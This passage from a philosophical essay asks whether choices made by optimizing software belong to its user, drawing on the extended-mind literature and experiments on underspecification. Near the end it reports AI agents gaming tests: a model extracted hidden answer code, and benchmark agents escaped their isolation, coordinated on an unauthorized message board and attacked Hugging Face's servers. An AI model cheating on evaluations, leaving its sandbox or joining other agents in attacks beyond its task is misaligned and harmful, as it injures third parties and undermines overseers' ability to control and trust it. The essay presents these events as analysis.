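Suppose the software's roster costs €4,000, and the alternative is last week's roster, which costs €4,300. The manager cares only about cost. If last week's roster also cost €4,000, she would be just as happy to keep it, so she intends to affect the cost. If instead the only change to last week's roster were that Bashir worked nights, it would still cost €4,300 and she would still prefer to run the software, so she doesn't intend to affect who drives at night.

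A foreseen side effect also fails the test. She may expect the new roster to wake the neighbours at five in the morning, but she wouldn't be any keener to keep last week's roster if it woke them too.

Now suppose she knows that €60 of the saving comes from splitting Ana's day and €240 from better routes. Adding only the split to last week's roster would reduce its cost to €4,240, and adding only the better routes would reduce it to €4,060. Both are needed to make that roster as good as the new one, so she intends both as means. If she knows nothing about the split, it isn't among her beliefs, so it can't count as intended under the definition.

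One can run the same calculation with the software's objective in place of the manager's values. The best roster that doesn't split Ana's day costs €4,060, and adding the split would make it just as good as the roster the software returned. By this definition, the software therefore intends to split Ana's day, while the manager, who hasn't seen the roster, doesn't.

The answer depends on which alternatives one allows. If they include the same roster with Carol on nights instead of Bashir, the software could have done equally well by returning that roster, and the definition implies that the software intended nothing by returning Bashir's version. This is plausible for the choice of driver but strange for the split, which both versions contain.

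Few people would say that scheduling software has intentions in the ordinary sense, but the definition requires only something that plays the role of beliefs and values, and a table of costs and an objective can do that. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a related definition for AI agents. The calculation still gives the gap-filling view a precise form, since it shows how a search can select a means for the sake of a person's goal without the person intending that means. A defender of the tool view can reply that the software selected the split only because the manager had asked it to cut costs. That is true, and if every cheapest roster splits Ana's day, the manager's objective determined the split, but the manager still didn't intend it.

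### Responsibility when nobody intended the harm

People are often responsible for harm they didn't intend, such as accidents they caused by being careless. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines threaten this kind of responsibility too, because their makers and operators are in principle unable to predict what the machines will do and so can't be responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap* that traditional ideas about responsibility can't close.

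Unpredictability alone seems too weak to support this conclusion. Someone who drops bricks off a roof in the dark can't predict where they will land, but he is responsible if one hits a passer-by, because he knew that might happen. The depot manager likewise couldn't predict the roster but knew that the software would take any legal saving it found. A gap is more plausible when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm.

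"Responsible" also has several meanings. The manager may not be to blame for Ana's first split shift, but she may still owe Ana an explanation, and she ought to change the settings so it doesn't happen again.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that people who worry about responsibility gaps have misunderstood what kind of agency machines have. He accepts that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated agency, but denies that they act on their own, since people start, supervise and manage them. He regards the human and the machine as collaborators, with the human as the principal, and concludes that there is much less reason to fear a responsibility gap.

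One objection is that real collaborators share a goal and adjust to each other, which much current software can't do. If so, the manager is using an instrument, and people are responsible for how they use instruments. Both accounts give the tool view some support on blame, but they don't show that she intended the split shift, and they depend on how well she could supervise the software. It would be unfair to call her its supervisor if she had thirty seconds to approve a roster of 200 drivers.

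Another approach is to treat agency as spread across a network of people and machines. In a hospital, a diagnosis may depend on a doctor, a patient, a scanner, a trained model and the managers who bought it. This describes how the diagnosis came about, but a patient with a complaint still needs to know who should answer it.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for a person to be in control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew they might have to answer for what it did.

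The depot's software tracked the manager's reason to save money. If she also had a reason not to leave drivers waiting three hours without pay, the software didn't track that reason, so she lacked control over the split in this sense. The tracing condition is easier to meet, because she understood that the software would return any legal saving. In Bashir's case, she had no reason on the first night to prefer one driver over another, so there was nothing to track. By the fiftieth night she had such a reason, and software that still compared only that day's costs would fail the tracking condition.

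Tracking doesn't require the manager to foresee anything. Software that responded to her concern for the drivers by giving Ana an unbroken shift would meet the condition even if the manager had never heard of split shifts. Tracking is therefore a more practical standard for delegated search than intention, since nobody can intend every detail of a roster for 200 drivers. It also means a person could remain in control, in this sense, of a system that made nearly all the choices for her.

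## Philosophical arguments about tools as part of the user's mind

Arguments about intention and control usually treat the depot manager and her software as separate, but some philosophers think that a tool can become part of its user's mind. If the scheduling software is part of the manager's mind, then perhaps she did choose Bashir for the night shift, using a part of her mind that runs on a computer.

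### The parity principle

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head to see whether it will fit, or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite a calculation that a quarter turn takes about a second in the head and about 0.3 seconds with the button. They also cite evidence that players often use the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place.

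Clark and Chalmers also describe a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of her thinking, and the button does the same job from outside her skull. They argue that we can't exclude the button just because it is outside, since the dispute is about whether the mind stops at the skull. They conclude that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the *parity principle*.

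Clark and Chalmers give another example that is closer to search. A Scrabble player rearranges her letter tiles until she sees a word, and they count the rearranging as part of her thought. This is easy to accept because she moves every tile and recognizes the word herself.

Suppose she types her letters into a program instead, and it returns "cwm", a word she has never seen. To apply the parity principle, we have to imagine "cwm" coming into her head without her recognizing it as a word. We might not call this her idea.

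### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers also argue that beliefs can be partly outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

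They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

A calculator, a notebook and an AI system that searches for plans compare as follows:

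| Feature | Calculator | Otto's notebook | AI system that searches for plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | For some people | Yes | For some people |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Automatic trust | Yes | Yes | Often, though not always wisely |
| Past endorsement | Of the method, but not the answer | Yes | Of the objective, but not the plan |

The requirements of constant use and easy access are becoming easier to meet. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their tests unless someone was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. Many people now fit that description. Brief interruptions don't matter much either, since Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower and Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps.

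The past endorsement criterion is harder for the schedule to meet. Otto wrote down the museum's address because he believed it, but the manager had no opinion about splitting Ana's shift until the software returned a schedule that split it. The software therefore can't have retrieved a decision the manager had already made.

A calculator doesn't have this feature either, because someone who types 347 × 29 hasn't already accepted 10,063. Someone who works it out in her head hasn't already accepted the answer either, and mental arithmetic is certainly thinking. Clark and Chalmers use the four features to explain when a person has a standing belief, whereas reasoning often produces something new. An AI search is therefore more like working something out than remembering it.

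This comparison only partly supports the tool view. Arithmetic allows only one answer, while the manager's objective allowed three possible night drivers. If every cheapest schedule includes Ana's split shift, the shift follows from the objective much as 10,063 follows from the rules of arithmetic. But the manager may give up the objective when she sees how it affects Ana, whereas nobody gives up arithmetic because they dislike an answer.

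Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether past endorsement should be a requirement, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask, without answering, whether Otto would believe something that another person had added to his notebook. If past endorsement isn't necessary, a stranger could give Otto a belief by changing "53rd" to "51st" in the notebook. Otto would act on it like any other belief, but if he found out, he would probably feel tricked. Without the requirement, an AI system could qualify more easily as part of its user's mind, but qualifying would be weaker evidence that its choices were hers.

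Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can store our beliefs. A waiter, for example, might remember a regular customer's favourite meals. If he brings her usual order, he is relying on something she has already settled, but if he brings a new dish because he thinks she'll like it, he has made a choice for her, even if he turns out to be right. Similarly, an AI system that searches for plans mostly makes choices its user has not already settled.

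### Checking what the system returns

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), published in *Nature Communications*, Clark argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources. He thinks recognizing this should change how we view the threats and promise of AI. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* quotes him as writing, also in 2025, that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done". If he's right, users may not keep track of which parts of a plan they thought of and which came from the machine.

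Clark also asks users to develop new habits of checking, which he calls "extended cognitive hygiene". *Doom Researching* (2026) describes these as the critical practices people need so that delegating thinking improves their own thinking instead of degrading it. Clark wants people to be as careful about which kinds of thinking they let AI do for them as they already have to be about what they let into their minds. The depot manager, for instance, might ask where a schedule's saving comes from before accepting it, or compare the schedule with one she has drafted herself.

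These habits are hard to reconcile with automatic trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, while people should check what a language model tells them. It concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". For the tool view, this means that the more the manager checks the software's work, the less the software is like part of her mind, but the better her claim to have endorsed the schedule.

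One could answer that people check their own minds too. Someone who can't remember locking the front door may go back to look, and her memory is still part of her mind. So perhaps she only needs to trust something most of the time for it to be part of her mind. This would allow occasional checks, but a manager who has to question every schedule is treating the software more like a new colleague than like her memory.

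José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed the idea of "AI extenders" in 2019. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes it, an AI extender doesn't require automatic trust, so a user can check its output and still count it as extending her abilities. Unlike notebooks and calculators, AI extenders adapt and are capable in their own right. As a result, the user's abilities may atrophy, she may become dependent on the extender, or somebody may manipulate her through it.

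The risk of manipulation matters most to whether the optimization is the user's own. The maker of Otto's notebook can't change what Otto wrote in it, but the company that supplies an AI extender may be able to change what the extender recommends. A recommendation can therefore come from an extension of the user's abilities and still serve someone else's purposes.

### The coupling objection

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that Clark and Chalmers make a basic mistake, because something can be closely connected, or *coupled*, to a mind without being part of it. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also give the example of a thermostat whose metal strip expands when the room gets warmer. The strip and the room affect each other, but the expansion happens only in the strip.

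Clark replied that he meant the pencil can be part of a system that thinks, not that the pencil itself thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's brain doesn't think either, but it is part of a system that does. On his account, coupling matters because it can make an object a working part of such a system.

This seems a good answer to the joke, but it leaves open which couplings are close enough. It also supports the tool view less well for a search system than for a pencil, because the depot's software selects Bashir over Carol, whereas a pencil doesn't select one sum over another. Another manager who entered the same staff list and costs would get the same selection, which suggests that the selection depends little on the first manager's mind in particular.

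Adams and Aizawa also argue that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas real thoughts have meaning of their own. Clark replies that people can also think by picturing conventional symbols, such as a diagram they learned at school. The manager can picture a roster in her head too, so its use of conventional symbols can't show whether she or the software made the choices in it.

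Even when a person and a machine form one system, it may be unclear which is extending the other. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a program called Digital Andy that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. When a user asks a question, an app searches 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages and sends them to a language model with the question. Without the passages, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With them, it correctly identified Otto as the man with the notebook.

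Smart and his co-authors ask whether the publications are part of the model's extended memory, as the notebook is part of Otto's. They doubt it, partly because Otto decides when to open his notebook, while the model waits for whatever the app sends. The app starts and ends the process, so one could equally say that the model extends the app. They call this the *agency problem*, though the three disagree on how important it is.

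By this test, a manager who opens scheduling software whenever she needs a roster has a fairly good claim that it extends her, because she starts the search and acts on the result. But if an AI agent draws up a roster every night, chooses which records to consult, and messages her at six in the morning for approval, she may be extending the agent instead. The agent starts the process and consults her when it needs her, much as Otto consults his notebook.

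### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a category for results that fall between what a person creates intentionally and what an extended process produces. They think older accounts of the extended mind fit generative AI badly because, in those accounts, only the person generates anything. One of their examples is a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements too quickly for her to notice, so she may feel completely in command of her stroke.

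In their opening example, which doesn't involve AI, a speaker at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but gets stuck for a word while criticizing his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker finishes the sentence with it. The speaker already held the opinion and has made the word their own.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this *midtention*. In their definition, it occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional production of something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. Experiments would have to test whether people actually feel they own such results.

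They describe these processes along two dimensions. *Depth* is how finely the person's and the system's contributions are interwoven. At the shallow end, the person and the system exchange finished products, such as whole texts or pictures. At deeper levels, the system may contribute single words or even letters, and at the deepest it would be connected to the person's brain. *Width* is how much context the system responds to, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read.

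Midtention occurs at middle depths. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify typing a prompt and waiting for a complete picture as conversation. Most of the depot's scheduling also counts as conversation, because the manager states an objective and gets back a whole roster. This classification favours the gap-filling view, since we don't usually regard what someone else says in a conversation as our own.

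Width also matters in conversation. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast a landlord who picks the paint for a tenant's flat with a mother who picks a decoration her child has asked for. The mother knows her child's taste and will probably choose better, but she is still the one choosing. Likewise, an AI system that has read all the manager's messages will probably choose better for the manager, but the system is still making the choice.

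Suppose instead that the manager types the roster into a spreadsheet that suggests a name for each route, and she accepts "Bashir" with a keystroke. This is much closer to midtention. She can reject each name, which gives her a stronger claim to the roster than if she had received it whole. But she has only half a second to do so, and she may feel afterwards that she wrote the roster even if she never considered most of the names.

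Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, or what they would have said with more time. They may also adopt it out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. People can still feel like the author in all these cases, so that feeling doesn't guarantee that the result is authentically theirs.

They imagine a diner who wants a fresh white wine to go with fish. Her AI glasses, which are tuned to her tastes and can read the menu, whisper "Txakoli Generative", and she orders it. She might have chosen it anyway if she had noticed it on the list, but she might equally have chosen either of two others. The three wines were tied, as Ana, Bashir and Carol were, but here the glasses named one because the company behind it had paid for promotion. Tuning the glasses more closely to her tastes wouldn't solve the problem, because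 a company can tune them to its own interests at the same time, and she may have no way to tell.

### Whether being part of the mind would be enough

Even if the depot's software met every condition for being part of the manager's mind, it wouldn't follow that she endorsed its choices, because people disown some of what their own brains produce. A father carrying his baby downstairs may picture himself dropping it and be horrified. A writer may read back a sentence and decide it isn't what she meant. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Frankfurt thought the addict's desire to resist could be more truly his own than the craving, although both are in his mind.

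The same thing can happen with a roster. Suppose the manager writes one by hand every day and keeps giving Bashir the night route because his is the first name that comes to mind. If Carol points this out, the manager may say sincerely that she never meant to do it. The choice came from her brain, and she would probably accept some responsibility for it, but she hadn't endorsed it. If the software is part of her mind, its tendency to choose Bashir is at best hers in the same way.

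Supporters of the tool view might be satisfied with that. Many of our ideas come to us without our choosing them. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes, and we still call those ideas hers. If the gap-filling view requires people to approve every choice before it counts as their own, much ordinary thinking doesn't count as their own either.

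The gap-filling view therefore needs a reason to treat the manager's software differently from her habits. The most plausible reason is that her habits come from her own life and can change when she learns something, such as that Bashir is looking after his father, whereas the software's behavior comes from its vendor and can change with an update she never sees. This difference isn't absolute, since parents and advertisers also shape people's habits, and some software learns from its users.

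Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the software is part of the manager's mind, a vendor who secretly changes how it breaks ties may have done something as serious as interfering with her directly. She would then have a serious complaint against the vendor, but it would be odd to conclude that the software's new choices were her own.

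Clark and Chalmers also say that Otto himself is best regarded as a system made up of his body and his notebook. If the same is true of the manager, then "the manager chose Bashir" could be true simply because "the manager" now includes the software. But within this larger manager, the person set the objective and the software picked the name, and only the person has to explain the choice to Bashir.

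## Experiments on how AI systems fill in missing instructions

Experiments can show how much of scheduling software's output was determined by a manager's request, whether or not the software can be part of her mind. Researchers keep the request the same, change something it doesn't specify, and see which features of the output change.

### Classifiers that differ only in a random seed

Some of the clearest experiments used image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on *held-out* pictures, which are similar to the training pictures but not used in training. Training also uses random numbers to set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training data. These random numbers depend on a single number, the *seed*, and developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

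In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in arbitrary details. D'Amour and Heller describe the results more plainly in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021). One group consisted of fifty classifiers of a standard design called ResNet-50, trained with the same data and code but different random seeds. Their accuracy was practically identical on held-out pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

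The researchers then tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C, which contains the same test pictures with common kinds of damage, such as pixelation or motion blur. On some of these tests, the classifiers' results varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean pictures. In a made-up example, if the clean scores were within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, a spread a hundred times larger would put some damaged scores ten points apart. Much larger classifiers, first trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when the researchers changed the seed only in the last stage of training.

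In the second case, the researchers trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. They then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera not used for the training photographs. Performance varied more than one would expect from the standard tests. A clinic with the new camera might therefore get a good model or a poor one, and couldn't tell which from the developer's usual test. Models that recognize skin conditions varied in the same way across patients' skin types, although their overall accuracy was stable.

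D'Amour and Heller define *underspecification* as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their training and testing enforce. By this definition, the developers wanted something they failed to ask for, so the camera case differs from the depot manager's three-way tie, at least on the first night, when she had no preference to express. But the experiment alone can't show this difference, because fifty classifiers would disagree about blurred pictures just as much if their developer had never cared about blur.

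A defender of the tool view could say that the developer should add a test for every condition that matters, and D'Amour and Heller recommend such stress tests. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) instead tried to find the alternatives during training. They trained several models together under a constraint that forced each to compute something different. The models learned useful features that ordinary training misses, and combining these features produced a single model that did better on unfamiliar data.

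Teney and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on familiar data can't show which model will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. An eye specialist might, for example, supply the assumption that the tint of a photograph has nothing to do with the disease. If nobody supplies one, the seed and the training method's implicit bias will still determine which model training produces.

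### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

People who use language models mostly state their objectives in a *prompt*, a set of instructions in ordinary language. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who builds a travel adviser. In her prompt, she asks for a friendly tone and tells the model not to handle bookings, but she doesn't say whether it should warn people about the weather or remind them about visas.

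To study such omissions, Yang and colleagues compiled 60 requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They took some from prompts that developers had published and used a language model to generate others, based on either potential problems or the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the list, and the researchers kept each requirement that at least one reviewer considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements for its task and left out the rest. The researchers checked the outputs with short programs or with another language model, which agreed with human judgments about 96% of the time.

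Yang and colleagues count a model as having guessed an omitted requirement if at least 98% of its outputs meet it. This happened in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary. Many users want these things, and the companies that train the models have probably trained them to provide them. The rate was only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning about bad weather. A developer is also most likely to forget these, since she may never test the model on a trip in the rainy season.

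The guesses were also less stable than the models' responses to stated requirements. Rewriting other parts of the prompt changed how often a model met a requirement, and this varied more than twice as much when the prompt omitted that requirement. Model updates had a similar effect. Between the May and August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text when the prompt didn't ask for it, and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

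This comparison is unusually good at separating the developer's contribution from OpenAI's. The developer's prompt was the same before and after the update, so something OpenAI changed must have made the text harder to skim, though OpenAI may not have intended that effect either.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by stating every requirement, but the model may then meet each one less reliably. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With nineteen requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced these and may follow long instructions better.

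Yang and colleagues had more success with software that searches for the best set of requirements to state in the prompt. It tends to leave out requirements the model already meets by default. For the smaller model, the search improved average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

A developer who uses this software omits instructions on purpose. Suppose she leaves out "begin with a summary" because she has checked that the model always does so, while a second developer leaves it out because he never thought about summaries. Their prompts and results are identical. Only the first developer endorsed the summary in advance, but comparing outputs could not reveal this. One would have to ask them, and Yang and colleagues did not study developers at work.

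Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts even when the researchers left those requirements out. A developer who writes "begin with a summary" clearly intends the summary, but her instruction often makes no difference because the model would have included one anyway.

### Coding agents that ask and coding agents that assume

An agent that changes software over dozens of steps can build later work on an early guess, so it has more reason to ask for missing details than a travel adviser that forgets about visas in a single answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding agents ask and how much asking helps.

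The researchers started with 500 real reports of problems in Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-4o rewrote every report as a short summary, leaving out most of the detail, especially code and error messages. Agents then worked on the problems with either the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full report, answered only from what it knew, and otherwise said that it didn't have the information.

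When the agents were given the summary and not encouraged to ask questions, they almost never did. When the researchers required questions, every model fixed more problems, with gains of up to 74%, enough to take an agent from 20 fixes in 100 to about 35. The answers didn't make up for everything the summary had lost. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, performed 89% as well as it did with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B performed only 54% as well.

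In a second experiment, agents received either a full report or a summary at random and could decide whether to ask questions. Neutral instructions said they could ask if anything was unclear, while strong instructions said that asking was critical to success. A good agent would ask about nearly all the summaries and almost none of the full reports.

| Model | Asked about summaries, neutral | Asked about full reports, neutral | Asked about summaries, strong | Asked about full reports, strong |
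|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When strongly encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, which shows no ability to tell a complete task from an incomplete one. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often when its instructions pushed harder for questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even though it is about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4. How much say a user gets can therefore depend on which model she has and how someone worded its instructions. All six models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

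Instead of asking, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the project's code at length and tried several fixes. Qwen 3 Coder relied more on what it had learned in training, and it sometimes guessed the missing details correctly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that these correct guesses inflated its score, and they mention that some models may have seen the problems during training. An agent that remembers the original fix doesn't need to work out what the user wants.

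The default also matters less for some missing details than for others. An agent that finds a bug has made no choice on the user's behalf, because the bug's location is a fact about the code. Whether a program should stop or continue after a bad input is a preference, which the code may not reveal. Sonnet models tended to respect this difference, exploring the code first and then asking mostly about how the program should behave, with about four questions per task. Qwen, when forced to ask, averaged six questions and learned little more, while DeepSeek often asked for technical details that a user wouldn't know.

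Asking questions gives the user a real choice, but the agent decides which options to offer. Suppose a scheduling agent asks the depot manager whether she prefers early or late starts but doesn't ask about split shifts. She decides the starting times, but the agent still decides whether Ana gets a split shift with three unpaid hours.

*ClarEval* (2026) makes coding tasks incomplete by removing the goal, leaving out a necessary constraint or using vague terms. At the depot, a vague request might be for a "good" schedule, and one without a constraint might leave out the rules on working hours. In both cases, the manager has still supplied some direction. But if she sends the lists of drivers and routes and says only "make a schedule", the agent has to decide whether to aim for low cost, short days or something else. The tool view then has very little basis for calling the search her own optimization.

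Other researchers are trying to improve the questions that AI systems ask. For example, *Asking What Matters* (2026) works on training coding agents to ask better questions, partly to reduce the burden on users.

### Scores that allow unwanted routes

An incomplete objective can also allow a result that its author would reject at once. Researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures have seen many cases of this kind of specification gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects their stories of evolution subverting their intentions or exposing bugs they hadn't noticed. It explains that such stories seldom reach scientific papers because researchers fix the bug and run the experiment again. A collection of anecdotes can therefore show that specification gaming happens in many settings, but not how often.

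OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The agent earned rewards by collecting targets along the course, and it learned to collect the same few repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Some current systems explicitly separate the objective from the search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied the AlphaEvolve system to 67 mathematical problems. The user typically writes an *evaluator*, a program that scores candidates. A language model then varies the better candidates, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. The candidates are usually programs that search for a solution. For most of the problems, the system found the best solution already known, and for several it found a better one.

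In one example, the task is to connect as many pairs of 50 points as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four points. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 connections. A natural way to score a candidate is to count its connections and subtract a penalty for each forbidden loop.

The size of the penalty turns out to matter. Adding one connection to the Hoffman–Singleton graph creates one triangle and six loops of four. If the penalty is 1 point per loop, the score falls from 175 to 169. If it is 0.1, the score rises:

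$$176-7\times 0.1=175.3.$$

With the smaller penalty, the score would reward breaking the rules, so a search could return a network that breaks them. Georgiev and colleagues report that the choice of evaluator strongly affects how well the system performs.

With a sound evaluator, their work is close to an ideal case for the tool view. When they wanted only a good construction, they did not mind whether the program that found it was easy to understand, and they had accepted in advance whatever the search settled about that program. The search also has its own bias, because looking for programs that build networks, rather than for networks directly, favours networks with a short description. Massalin's superoptimizer similarly favoured short programs.

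The mathematicians also had little trouble saying what a correct answer was. For much of programming, people disagree about that, and the disagreement can greatly change a measurement. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

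METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

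The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's success rate, even when its behavior stays the same. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the four disputed tasks are excluded.

METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task doesn't allow. These have different implications for the tool view. Suppose a user says only "make the tests pass", and the agent finds a copy of the expected answers and returns them. The agent has gamed her objective, but the result still meets it because the tests pass. If she had also said "don't look for the answers", the same result would not meet her objective, and the agent would have disobeyed her.

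On the tool view, the first agent's result is the user's own optimization, which she will find hard to accept. A defender of this view can reply that she assumed the solution would be honest, but then the agent had to infer part of her objective. METR suspects that the exact wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, which suggests that at least some of the difference comes from what people write.

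OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had seen confidential information. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assigned tasks. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

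Many of them got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported in August that they gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

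METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given unintentionally impossible tasks, because the software they had to break into couldn't be broken into in the intended way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up and that some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked, whereas a person with an impossible assignment would probably report back at some point.

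In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. METR's account fits the evidence better because most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept going because they expected the scorer to also check how they had found it.

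OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary cause, and different agents may have had different reasons. METR's investigators examined about 1,300 long transcripts with help from AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. Their conclusion about motive is therefore a judgement about most of the attack and may not hold for every agent.

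The agents expected a check that didn't exist. They had read about it in public material on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the scorer looked only for the flag, so everything they did to satisfy the check was useless, even for raising their scores.

This is awkward for the tool view. OpenAI supplied the general aim, since it set the tasks and its scorer determined which agents passed, but the check that kept so many agents working was never part of its objective. A defender could answer that the agents were mistaken about the objective, as a taxi driver might take someone to the wrong station. That would explain why they aimed at the wrong thing, but not why they attacked another company to get there. METR also found that agents joined the attack even after recognizing that it was outside their tasks.

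Training may be part of the explanation. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. If so, OpenAI's rewards helped produce a tendency the company didn't want. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hard-coded test answers, nobody had written a rule calling for it. OpenAI calls the agents' actions dangerous and says that "no human directed" them. This describes where the direction came from but doesn't settle whether the law should hold the company responsible.

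Some of the direction came from other agents. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the causes of the incident, and some agents stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. One agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that the user had asked it to break into the assigned software, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

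## Experiments on how people assign blame, credit and ownership

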